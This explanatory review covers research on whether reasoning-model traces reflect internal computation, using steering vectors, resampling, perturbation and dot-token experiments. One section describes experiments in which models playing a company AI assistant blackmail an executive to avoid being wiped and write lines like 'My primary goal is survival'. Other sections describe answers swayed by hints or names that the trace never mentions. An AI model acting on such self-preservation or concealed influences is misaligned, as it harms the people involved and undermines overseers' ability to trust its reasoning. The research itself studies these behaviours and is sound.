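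A direction that detects a trait well may also be poor at producing it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two averages were and how well the resulting vector steered the model. Researchers therefore need to test detection and steering separately. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, records a judge's rating of the text, the score along the vector and the model's choices in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

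### Do the scores match the text?

Herrmann and colleagues' first test used 2,660 multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled every paragraph of the traces with one of the eight roles. For each paragraph, the researchers ranked the roles by their average scores in the activations. They then averaged 1/rank for the labelled role across paragraphs. If the labelled role came first, second and fourth in three paragraphs, the result would be (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 ≈ 0.58. Random rankings of eight roles give 0.34 on average.

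A second baseline ranked the roles by how common their labels were and applied that ranking to every paragraph, without using the activations.

| Model | Ranking by activations | Most common labels first |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The activations beat the frequency baseline in only two of the four models, and in one of those by only 0.01. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the one model without reasoning training, they did barely better than chance.

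The labels may explain part of this. A paragraph can include exploration, calculation and checking, but the judge had to choose a single role for it. The comparison also puts the activations at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers adjusted the scores before ranking the roles so that each role had the same average over all the traces. This removes any information about which roles are common. The activations of the three reasoning models reached 0.47 to 0.54 without that information, so they do contain some information about the text. A more useful test would measure how much adding the activations to the role frequencies improves the ranking.

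Even then, position in the trace could explain much of the match. Interpreters appear at the start and arbiters at the end, so a ranking based only on a paragraph's position would probably beat the frequency baseline, and activations may simply track that position.

### Do the scores predict correct answers?

In the second test, the researchers used the eight scores to predict whether an answer was right. They summarised each trace by its average scores in 20 successive parts, plus measures such as how much each score varied and its value at the last token. A simple classifier using this summary predicted correctly about 61% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. The 61% was for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. That model answered about 63% of a separate set of similar questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would probably have done as well.

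For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with eight random directions in place of the eight persona vectors. The persona vectors did not clearly do better. So although the predictions for the reasoning models contain information about correctness, that information doesn't appear to come from the roles.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the strongest single predictor was a high monitor score at the last token, which indicated a wrong answer. Herrmann and colleagues interpret this as the model still monitoring its reasoning when it should have committed to an answer. A simpler explanation may be their limit of 3,072 tokens, because a model that reaches it stops in the middle of its reasoning without giving an answer. Such a trace would probably have a high monitor or analyst score and a low arbiter score at its last token, and it would count as wrong. Almost any direction could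 separate unfinished traces from finished ones, which would help explain why random directions did so well. This explanation would also fit their finding that last-token scores were among the best predictors for all three reasoning models but not for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which writes no long trace.

### How many directions are there?

The random directions may also have done well because the eight persona vectors are not very different from each other. Herrmann and colleagues measured this using the *effective rank*. They placed the eight vectors in a matrix and used a standard method, singular value decomposition, to find how much of their total variance lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If *p*ᵢ is the share along direction *i*, the effective rank is

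*r* = 1 / Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²

The effective rank is 8 if eight directions share the variance equally, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) ≈ 2.6. The models' values were 3.74 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 2.83 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 2.68 for Phi-4-reasoning and 1.85 for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B.

The eight named roles behave more like two to four separate signals. The solver and verifier vectors overlapped especially strongly, so when one score rose, the other would usually rise too (or fall, since the measure of overlap ignores the sign). During the 391 question, it would be hard to tell from these scores whether the model was multiplying 17 by 23 to find the answer or to check it.

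The low rank doesn't prove that the model has only two to four modes of reasoning, because all the vectors came from the same prompt template. Each one compares an instruction to do something with an instruction to avoid it, and whatever those instructions have in common would appear in all eight vectors and lower the rank. Overlap also isn't unique to these roles. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the directions for the five main personality traits also depended on each other.

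### Does steering with the roles help?

For the third test, the researchers took the five scores that best predicted correctness in particular parts of the trace. They then ran the model on 504 new questions, adding or subtracting the corresponding persona vectors when it reached those parts.

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% |
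| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% |

The three gains amount to about 4, 11 and 22 questions. If the steered and unsteered runs were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 3 percentage points, so none of the gains is clearly more than chance. Comparing the runs question by question could be more precise, but Herrmann and colleagues report no significance estimates and advise caution about the smaller gains. Phi-4-reasoning's 14.5-point drop is far too large to be chance.

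They had chosen the steering layer and strength using a different set of personas, including "creativity" and "agreeableness", and suggest choosing both again for Phi-4-reasoning. That might well prevent the damage. But this test didn't compare the roles with random directions, so even a large gain would not have shown that the roles were responsible. In one printed example, steering towards the arbiter made the model stop reasoning soon after it committed to a solution. If unfinished traces are common, any direction that shortens traces could raise accuracy.

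### Comparing the two studies

The polylogue study by Herrmann and colleagues differs too much from Kim and colleagues' work to count as a failed replication. Kim and colleagues steered one distilled Llama model with a feature for expressions of surprise, while Herrmann and colleagues used four other models and vectors built from instructions to play a role. The tasks also differed: the first study used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with unlimited attempts, and the second used multiple-choice questions on law or biology. A model could easily solve more Countdown problems when it writes "oh" and "wait" without having a separate internal direction for a verifier.

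Both sets of results are compatible with the fairly modest claim that reasoning models have internal states that affect how they continue, including whether they question what they have just written, and that these states don't correspond neatly to the voices a reader finds. The evidence doesn't establish this, because neither study tested the voices themselves. Kim and colleagues had a model's activations and a judge that assigns every token of a trace to a voice, but they didn't check whether the activations change where the judge places a change of voice. Herrmann and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a fixed set of eight roles, whereas the judge's voices differ from trace to trace.

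### Baselines for a claim of internal voices

A direct test would try to predict from the activations which voice a passage belongs to. The predictions should at least be more accurate than guesses based on how common each voice is and where in the trace it usually appears. They should also be more accurate than those of a classifier that sees only the words, since the activations at a token contain a lot of information about the wording of the text so far. Finally, they should stay accurate when the text is paraphrased to remove "wait" and "but" while preserving the reasoning.

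Tests of both prediction and steering need random directions for comparison. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers models with vectors for critical and conformist roles, and compares each vector with ten random ones at the same strength because a single random vector could do unusually well or badly by chance.

Outperforming random directions can be too weak a test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models towards a task and compared the effect with that of other directions of equal length. In Llama, the task's own direction had an effect of 0.82, while the four others ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In Qwen, the task's own direction had an effect of 0.54, which was higher than a random direction's 0.18 but lower than the 0.61 to 0.67 of three structured directions. A "sceptic" direction should therefore have to outperform directions for unrelated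 traits, such as politeness or a formal style, as well as random ones.

Tests of whether steering improves accuracy should control for the amount of text the model writes. Researchers could give the unsteered model as many tokens or attempts as the steered one, or simply tell it to continue. In an experiment by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro that involved no steering, a second attempt with an added "wait" was enough to raise accuracy in mathematics.

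The most demanding test compares the model that wrote the trace with a second model that only reads it. If changes of voice can be detected from the reader's activations as well as from the writer's, then the voices can be recovered from the text alone, and the writer's activations add no evidence for internal voices. The claim would be much stronger if the writer's activations predicted the next voice before its first word appeared, and did so better than the reader's.

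## Does what the trace says drive the answer?

Activations can show whether a voice has a counterpart inside the model, but not whether the answer depends on the text attributed to that voice. Researchers can test for this dependence without looking inside the network. They interrupt a trace, let the model continue many times with a passage present, missing or altered, and check whether the final answers change.

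### The advantage of a step

Resampling a trace this way just before and just after a step shows how much the step changed the odds of each final answer.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call this change the step's *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning. If *s* is the prompt and the trace so far, and *a* is the next step,

V(*s*) = probability of the outcome when the model continues from *s*

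Q(*s*, *a*) = probability of the outcome when the model continues from *s* followed by *a*

advantage = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Suppose a model working on 391 has tried 7 and 11 without success, and 30 of 50 continuations from that point end in "no". It then writes "391 is 400 − 9", and 49 of 50 continuations end in "no". The estimated advantage of that sentence is 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38. The outcome can be either the correct answer or the answer the original trace reached. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer, because they want to know what led the model to it, whether or not it was correct.

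In one trace on a competition geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and checked again. The probability of its eventual answer, which was correct, did not change. Much later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" and found that it had given a coordinate the wrong sign. The probability rose from about 52 to 94%. An LLM judge looking for voices would probably assign both passages to the same sceptical checker. The second is more specific, so a careful reader might suspect that it matters more, but the sentence alone doesn't show that the error is at point A.

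Estimates like these are noisy. Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations per step, which may only be enough to reliably detect changes of about 28 percentage points or more between neighbouring steps. Detecting a change of 10 points could take about 392 per step. They therefore assumed that the probability stays level for a stretch and then jumps, which let them pool the continuations from the whole stretch. They called a step *consequential* if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 points and could locate the jump at that step. When they split the continuations in half, 97% to 99% of the consequential steps found in one half replicated in the other.

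Consequential steps are rare. They made up about 1.8% of steps in responses from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and about 0.5% in the long traces the model writes in its thinking mode.

### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du and colleagues asked LLM judges to estimate each step's advantage from the text. They scored the resulting rankings on a scale where 1 means that all the consequential steps come first and a random ranking gets about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 because the labels contain sampling error. To estimate a realistic maximum, or *noise ceiling*, the researchers ranked the steps using half of the continuations and scored that ranking against labels from the other half, which gave about 0.6. The best judge scored 0.065 on one set of problems and 0.080 on another, so the ceiling was six to nine times as high as the best judge's scores.

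Training a model for this task helped, but mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. The trained model scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those responses for familiar kinds of problem, about half the ceiling. It scored no more than 0.10 on responses that ended in a correct answer. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong responses may be easier because the consequential step is often the one that contains the answer, which is easy to spot.

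The judges failed partly because a step's advantage depends, by definition, on what the model would have written otherwise, and the text of one trace doesn't contain those alternatives. Writing "391 is 400 − 9" could determine whether a weak model finds the factors but make no difference to a strong one that always finds them. The result is good evidence that a reader can't tell from a passage's tone or topic how much it changed the outcome, but it doesn't show that the judges misunderstood the mathematics.

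Du and colleagues conclude from the same measurements that thinking mode leaves more problems "effectively solved before the response begins". The share of responses in which the correct answer was more likely than not at every step, including the first, rose from 24% without thinking mode to 61% with it. Few of the additional correct answers came from traces that started badly and recovered.

That conclusion is too strong if it means the model already has the answer. When the model continues from the first step, it still writes the rest of a trace before answering. A high probability at that step means the model nearly always reaches the right answer by some route, and it may need the trace to do so. The 61% may also be too high, because the researchers left out traces of more than 600 steps, which were probably attempts at harder problems.

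Du and colleagues give an example of a necessary step with an advantage of zero. When a strong model evaluates a logical expression, every continuation may work out the same subexpression and reach the right answer. Writing down the subexpression's value then has an advantage of zero, even though a wrong value would have led to a wrong answer. An advantage of zero therefore doesn't show that the answer is independent of the step. Testing that requires removing the step and preventing the model from writing it again.

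### Removing an idea that comes back

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a way to test this in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. The model plays an AI assistant at a company and learns from the company's emails that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, the researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence.

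They measured a sentence's *resilience* in the following way. They restarted the model just before the sentence and looked in the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two were similar enough, they restarted again just before the new one. The resilience is the number of rounds until nothing similar appears. They then compared the outcomes with the original sentence present to the outcomes when its content stayed absent for the whole trace. With six possible outcomes *o*, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail,

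importance = Σₒ p(*o* without the content) · ln( p(*o* without the content) / p(*o* with the sentence) )

This is zero if removing the content changes nothing.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, an importance of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan mattered considerably more. A simpler measure, in which a sentence was replaced but its content could return later, gave all types of sentence roughly equal importance.

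The finding about plans follows partly from the method. If no sentence resembling "email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair" appears in a trace, the trace is unlikely to end in that email. The finding about self-preservation is more informative, because a model could easily plan blackmail without mentioning survival. But it applies only to statements about self-preservation in the trace. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, and a tendency to avoid shutdown could affect the model's choices without appearing in the trace. Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and don't claim it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

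Altering a trace by hand can also give a misleadingly small effect. In another experiment, the researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces had almost no effect. Sentences the model itself produced when restarted at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The network has no record of who wrote a sentence, so the difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the preceding text. The pattern was less clear in mathematics, where handwritten insertions were more likely than the model's own to change its next steps.

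### Influences that the trace doesn't mention

Macar and colleagues also studied hints that affect an answer without appearing in the trace. They gave a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

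They then removed the hint from the prompt, transplanted the first sentence of the trace, and ran 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the trace they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused most of it. Traces written with the hint also contained the word "wait" 30% less often than traces written without it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and these biases add up.

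The experiment shows that the text can carry the hint's influence after the hint is removed. The hinted answer became more likely as more of the trace was transplanted, but this is weaker evidence that the hint biased each step. The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and transplanting more of any such trace should have this effect, whether or not the model saw a hint when writing it. A useful control would be traces that reached the same wrong answer without the hint.

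Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt and got a different result. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, with or without a sentence saying that an expert thought they had not. Adding the expert's view cut the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15% and raised the share that agreed with the expert from 37% to 95%. When the prompt included the expert's view, it had usually settled the answer before the trace began.

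That looks more like a justification written after the fact than like nudged reasoning, but the two results are compatible. The expert's view may make nearly every continuation reach the same verdict, and the arguments in each one may still be enough to persuade the model on their own. The hints also differed in strength. Macar and colleagues point out that hints like the professor's usually fail to change the answer, which is a fair reason to doubt that their model had settled on the hinted answer from the start.

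Something the prompt doesn't present as a reason can also influence the answer. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using identical résumés with different names. Traces on this kind of task almost never mention ethnicity or gender. The researchers grouped similar sentences and used resampling to estimate how each group affected the decision. For one résumé, writing "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. For another, noting that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points.

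Sentences that favoured an interview appeared somewhat more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a White man. The correlation was modest (*r* = 0.25). In a separate regression, which sentences were present accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these two groups. That figure is probably less reliable than the resampling, because a sentence that nearly states the decision would also seem to explain it. Still, the study shows how a name could influence which considerations come up without any voice in the trace mentioning the name.

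### Text after the answer has settled

Conversely, a passage can be long and have no effect on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces from three open models after each sentence and forced the model to answer immediately. This shows whether the model can already give its eventual answer. Resampling lets the model keep reasoning after the cut, so it shows whether the model is likely to reach that answer.

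The model's confidence typically jumped at a single sentence. In traces from GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call this point the *commitment boundary*. It came after 13% to 23% of the trace in a Gemma model and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. After it, the models often expressed doubt and rechecked their work, but the forced answer rarely changed. The forced answer changed more before the boundary, and many traces passed through one or more confident wrong guesses that the model later dropped.

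To test both sides of the boundary, the researchers slightly altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on hard competition problems. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers altered | Numbers before the boundary | Numbers after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When they altered the later numbers, they left the earlier ones intact. The later text also has some influence, since altering half its numbers changed the answer 28% of the time.

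They also analysed only traces on problems the model could not answer correctly without reasoning. On easier problems, the answer may settle even earlier.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, scored individual steps by altering their numbers. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too:

*N* = P(answer | step intact) − P(answer | step altered), with earlier steps intact

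*S* = P(answer | step intact) − P(answer | step altered), with earlier steps altered

score = (|*N*| + |*S*|) / 2

The answer is the one the model gives after its full trace. *N* measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier steps are intact, and *S* measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when they are not. Suppose that altering a check of 17 × 23 lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. Then *N* is 0.02, *S* is 0.30, and the score is their average, 0.16. The check is nearly redundant in the original trace, but the model uses it when the earlier steps are wrong.

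Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. By this definition, about 35% of steps in the large open model Kimi-K2.6 were decorative on a standard set of mathematics problems, and nearly 60% in the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Some decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the model wrote a correct check but then used an altered number from earlier in the trace instead.

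Steps that appear to have no effect on the answer individually could still affect it together. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing single steps was uninformative, because the model could recover the answer from the others. Zhao and colleagues' strongest evidence therefore comes from deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps at once. The accuracy of Nemotron3-Super-120B, another open model, stayed mostly intact after this deletion, but fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

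### When the last line gives the answer away

Studies that alter a trace have another weakness. Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model that reads the solution may copy its answer from that line. If it does, altering the end of the solution will lower accuracy a lot, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the important reasoning happens there.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested whether what the trace says drives the answer, using worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Altering the last third of a solution cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the line stating the answer, the same alteration cut accuracy by 4 points. He then combined right and wrong steps with right and wrong answer lines, and the table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy for each combination.

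| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered far more than the steps, but larger models were less easily misled. When the steps were correct and the answer line was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B 1% of the time.

Garcia recommends that anyone who alters reasoning steps check how often the model can answer from the question alone, record where the answer appears in the text, and test every position. In Zhao and colleagues' study, a step that states the answer could get a high score because the model copies it, and they found that later steps tended to score higher. Copying could also explain some of the changed answers when Scalena and colleagues altered numbers after the commitment boundary, since models often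 repeat their answer there.

The problem shouldn't be exaggerated, because Garcia's main tests used benchmark solutions that the models had not written, and the effect nearly disappeared at 32 billion parameters. Resampling is also less exposed to the problem, because it leaves the model's text unaltered and because Du and colleagues excluded the sentence that gives the final answer and everything after it.

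### Traces without relevant content

Some researchers doubt that the meaning of a trace matters at all. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained three small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, each on 500,000 mazes of one type. One model learned from paths alone. Another also saw a correct record of a standard search algorithm working through each maze. A third saw the same records shuffled, so that each maze came with the record for a different maze. The table shows how often each model then found a valid path.

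| Training data | Same type of maze | Open, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Paths with correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Paths with shuffled traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The model trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was solving, yet it did slightly better than the model trained on correct ones. The advantage was much larger when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different type of training maze. In that version, further training with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56% to 89%, while the share of its successful responses that had a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

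*Position* (2025), from the same research group, concludes that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the traces mean. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the group's leader, Subbarao Kambhampati, compares a trace to mumbling words to jog one's memory.

The maze results are strong evidence that a trace can improve answers without describing how the model found them, but weak evidence that ordinary models ignore the content of their traces. Training on shuffled traces teaches a model that the trace is unrelated to the problem, so its content can't be what helps. A model trained on relevant text can use that text, and the experiments by Scalena, Macar and Garcia all show models doing so. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed also acknowledged that negative results from small open models may not apply to the newest commercial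 ones.

A model may benefit from a trace simply because the extra tokens let it do more computation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) isolated this effect by training a tiny model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. It failed on hard cases when it had to answer immediately, but got them all right when it first produced a row of dots. The model had to learn to use the dots from specially prepared examples, and commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on common tests.

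That last result is out of date. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, benefit from meaningless tokens without any special training. On sums such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3 was right 54% of the time when it answered immediately and about 72% after 100 or more dots or counting tokens. On small systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31% to 61%.

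Brauer and colleagues could also partly read what the model was computing. They took the activations at each dot in each layer and used them to score vocabulary tokens, much as the network does at its last layer. An LLM judge that saw the 50 highest-scoring tokens identified the intermediate values, such as Mozart's age, in 82% to 94% of cases.

To check whether the answer depended on the activations at the dots, the researchers copied them from one question into another. The answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The activations at the dots therefore carried information that affected the answer, although nobody could have read it from the text.

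However, dots can't replace every trace. Pfau and colleagues explain that the network processes all the dots in parallel, through the same fixed number of layers. A written result becomes input, so the next step can build on it. Problems that need a long series of dependent steps should therefore require a trace whose tokens carry information. In principle, the tokens could still carry it in a form that a human reader would misunderstand.

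### Testing a voice

None of these studies resampled the voices that an LLM judge finds in a trace, but several covered the kind of text that makes up a sceptical voice. Du and colleagues found that expressions of doubt were consequential more often than any other kind of step in Qwen3-1.7B's correct thinking traces on hard competition problems. Scalena and colleagues found similar language after the answer had settled, where it made little difference. A voice labelled "sceptical checker" may well include both kinds of passage, so its length and tone don't show how much it contributed. Influences such as a candidate's name or a calculation spread over dots would not appear as a voice.

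Researchers could test a particular voice by restarting the model just before that voice first appears, resampling until its objections are absent from the whole trace, and comparing the final answers. As in the steering experiments, they would need to compare traces of similar length. If the answers changed, that would be good evidence that the objections mattered. If they did not, the voice might have had no effect on the answer, or the model might have made the same check in words that no longer read as an objection.

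## Can an algorithm separate the strategies mixed in a model's responses?

Altabaa and Lafferty developed an algorithm that learns to separate a model's unlabeled responses into strategies, which a user could then select one at a time. It doesn't require someone to choose a passage first, as resampling does when testing whether a passage matters, or an LLM judge to decide which solutions share a method, as counting strategies does.

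### A router and a generator

The algorithm replaces the original (or *base*) model with two parts. A *router* reads the problem *x* and picks a latent value *z*, and a *generator* writes the response *y* given both. Together they should give each response the same probability as the base model does:

p(*y* | *x*) ≈ average of g(*y* | *x*, *z*) over values of *z* drawn from r(*z* | *x*)

This is the same mixture formula, except that *z* is now a list of 64 numbers instead of an entry in a short list of strategies. No one specifies in advance what *z* should mean. If the method works, values of *z* in one region will produce one strategy and values in another region will produce another.

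Both parts are the same network, a copy of the base model with a small number of trainable additions. Given the problem, the network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each of the 64 numbers in *z*, and the software draws *z* from these distributions. The software then converts *z* into a single artificial token, which the generator receives along with the problem.

Training also requires an *encoder*, another adapted copy of the base model. It reads the problem *x* and a finished response *y*, then infers a *z* with probabilities q(*z* | *x*, *y*). A finished sorting trace usually shows which algorithm it follows, so the encoder can pass this information to the generator through *z*. The encoder isn't needed after training.

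### Why the standard objective fails

The usual way to train such a system is to minimise the *variational objective*, which has two terms:

loss = average of −log g(*y* | *x*, *z*) + β · KL(q(*z* | *x*, *y*) ‖ r(*z* | *x*))

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is low when the generator assigns the response a high probability given the encoder's *z*. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for *z* is from the router's. It penalizes *z* for carrying information about the response that the router could not predict from the problem. In the standard version, β is 1.

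Suppose a base model sorts the list [5,2,8,1,4] with bubble sort half the time and merge sort half the time. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, while merge sort puts small groups in order and then combines them. The traces begin in the same way:

bubble sort: [2,5,8,1,4]; [2,5,1,8,4]; [2,5,1,4,8]; …; [1,2,4,5,8]

merge sort: [2,5,8,1,4]; [2,5,1,8,4]; [1,2,5,8,4]; [1,2,4,5,8]

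They part at the first number of the third list, which is 2 for bubble sort and 1 for merge sort. Everything before this fork is predictable, and so is everything after it, because the text then shows which algorithm the model is following. The whole trace therefore contains one bit of uncertainty, the equivalent of a coin toss. Two very different solutions have the same loss:

| Solution | Reconstruction loss | KL term | Total with β = 1 |
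|---|---|---|---|
| Generator ignores *z* | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| *z* specifies the algorithm | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Training starts from a copy of the base model, which already writes both kinds of trace in the right proportions without *z*. The model therefore starts at the first solution, and nothing in training pushes it away.

This failure is called *posterior collapse*. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes it as common when the generator is flexible, as text generators are. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that collapse occurs if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable. In the sorting example, if the generator ignores *z*, every value of *z* makes the observed trace equally likely, so the trace provides no information about *z*. Altabaa and Lafferty's problem is harder than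 the usual one because their generator never needed *z*, whereas other generators have to learn to work without it.

The standard objective did poorly at all three values of β that Altabaa and Lafferty tried (1, 0.1 and 0.01), even though lowering β should break the tie. At 0.1, the solution that uses *z* has a loss of only 0.1 bits. The lower values may not have helped because language-model training usually averages the loss over tokens. In a 40-token trace, the one bit at the fork then counts as 1/40 = 0.025, while the KL term stays at one bit. Using *z* would reduce the loss only if β were below 0.025, and even at 0.01 the reduction would be slight.

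### Measuring loss against the base model

Altabaa and Lafferty's remedy changes the reconstruction term in two ways. The first is to express it as a fraction of the base model's own loss. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the base model gave it:

*b*ₜ = −log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens)

If *c* is the average surprisal per token over many problems and responses, the new term is

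R = (1/*c*) · Σₜ *a*ₜ · [−log g(*y*ₜ | *x*, *z*, earlier tokens)]

In the simplest version, every token in a response of *T* tokens has the same weight, *a*ₜ = 1/*T*. A generator that copies the base model then has an average R of 1. If knowing *z* removes half the uncertainty in the responses, this average falls to 0.5.

In the sorting example, *c* is 0.025 bits. Ignoring *z* gives a total of 1 and using it gives β, so using *z* now gives a lower total for any β below 1.

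However, *c* is a constant, so dividing by it changes the best solution just as lowering β by the same factor, here 40, would. If the standard objective also averaged its loss over tokens, some of the new objective's advantage could come from effectively using lower values of β. Running the standard objective with much smaller values of β would show how much. The division is still convenient because it gives β a similar meaning for base models with very different losses.

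### Extra weight on surprising tokens

The second change puts more weight on tokens with high surprisal. The weights are proportional to *b*ₜ^γ, so a larger γ concentrates them more. For each response, Altabaa and Lafferty rescale the weights so that a copy of the base model would still have the same loss as before. They can also mix these weights with equal ones:

*a*ₜ = α · (1/*T*) + (1 − α) · *w*ₜ

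where *w*ₜ is the rescaled weight and α is between 0 and 1.

Real models are slightly unsure even of routine tokens. Suppose that the fork in the sorting trace has a surprisal of 1 bit and the other 39 tokens have 0.01 bits each. The fork's share of the base model's weighted loss depends heavily on the weights:

| Weights | Fork's share of the loss |
|---|---|
| Equal | 72% |
| Proportional to surprisal (γ = 1) | 99.6% |
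| Inversely proportional to surprisal | 2.5% |

If all tokens are weighted equally, a generator can still reduce its loss noticeably by getting better at predicting brackets and commas. If they are weighted in proportion to surprisal, it can reduce its loss almost only by learning from *z* which branch the response will take. But if routine tokens have almost no weight, the generator may get worse at writing them. Altabaa and Lafferty saw signs of this in their runs, so they kept some equal weighting.

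### A benchmark with hidden labels

To check whether *z* corresponds to strategies, they needed responses whose strategies they knew. They built six families of tasks with three strategies each:

| Task | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Add four one-digit numbers | left to right; right to left; in pairs |
| Sort five digits | bubble sort; insertion sort; merge sort |
| Find a shortest path on a 6 × 6 grid | right first; down first; alternating |
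| Solve *ax* + *b* = *c* | subtract then divide; divide then subtract; inverse operations |
| Convert a number to base 2, 4, 8 or 16 | repeated division; through binary; sum of place values |
| Add two three-digit numbers | carry from the right; partial sums from the left; rounding |

For each problem, a program picked a strategy at random, with equal chances, and wrote the corresponding trace. The researchers trained language models on these traces, starting from either small Qwen2.5 models or random weights. Each of these base models mixed the strategies in its responses. The researchers then froze each base model and trained a router and generator on its samples, using the strategy labels only for evaluation. Another program could check whether any trace was a valid solution and identify its strategy.

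Probes could often identify the strategy from the base model's activations, especially where the trace contained steps specific to that strategy. This confirms that the base model represents the strategy it is following, but doesn't show that it picked one in advance. The activations depend only on the text so far, so in the sorting example they are identical for both algorithms until the traces diverge, and no probe could do better than chance before then. After that, the text itself shows which strategy the model is following.

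For the same reason, a successful router and generator would be a new model that behaves like the base model, not a description of how the base model works. The router picks a strategy before the first token, while the base model in the example picks one by a random draw at the fork, but both can produce exactly the same responses.

### Testing whether *z* keeps its meaning

For a given problem, the benchmark's traces differ only because they use different strategies. So if *z* carries any information about the response beyond what the problem determines, that information must be about the strategy, apart from any errors the base model makes. Getting *z* to keep the same meaning across problems would be harder. A value that leads to merge sort on one list might lead to bubble sort on another.

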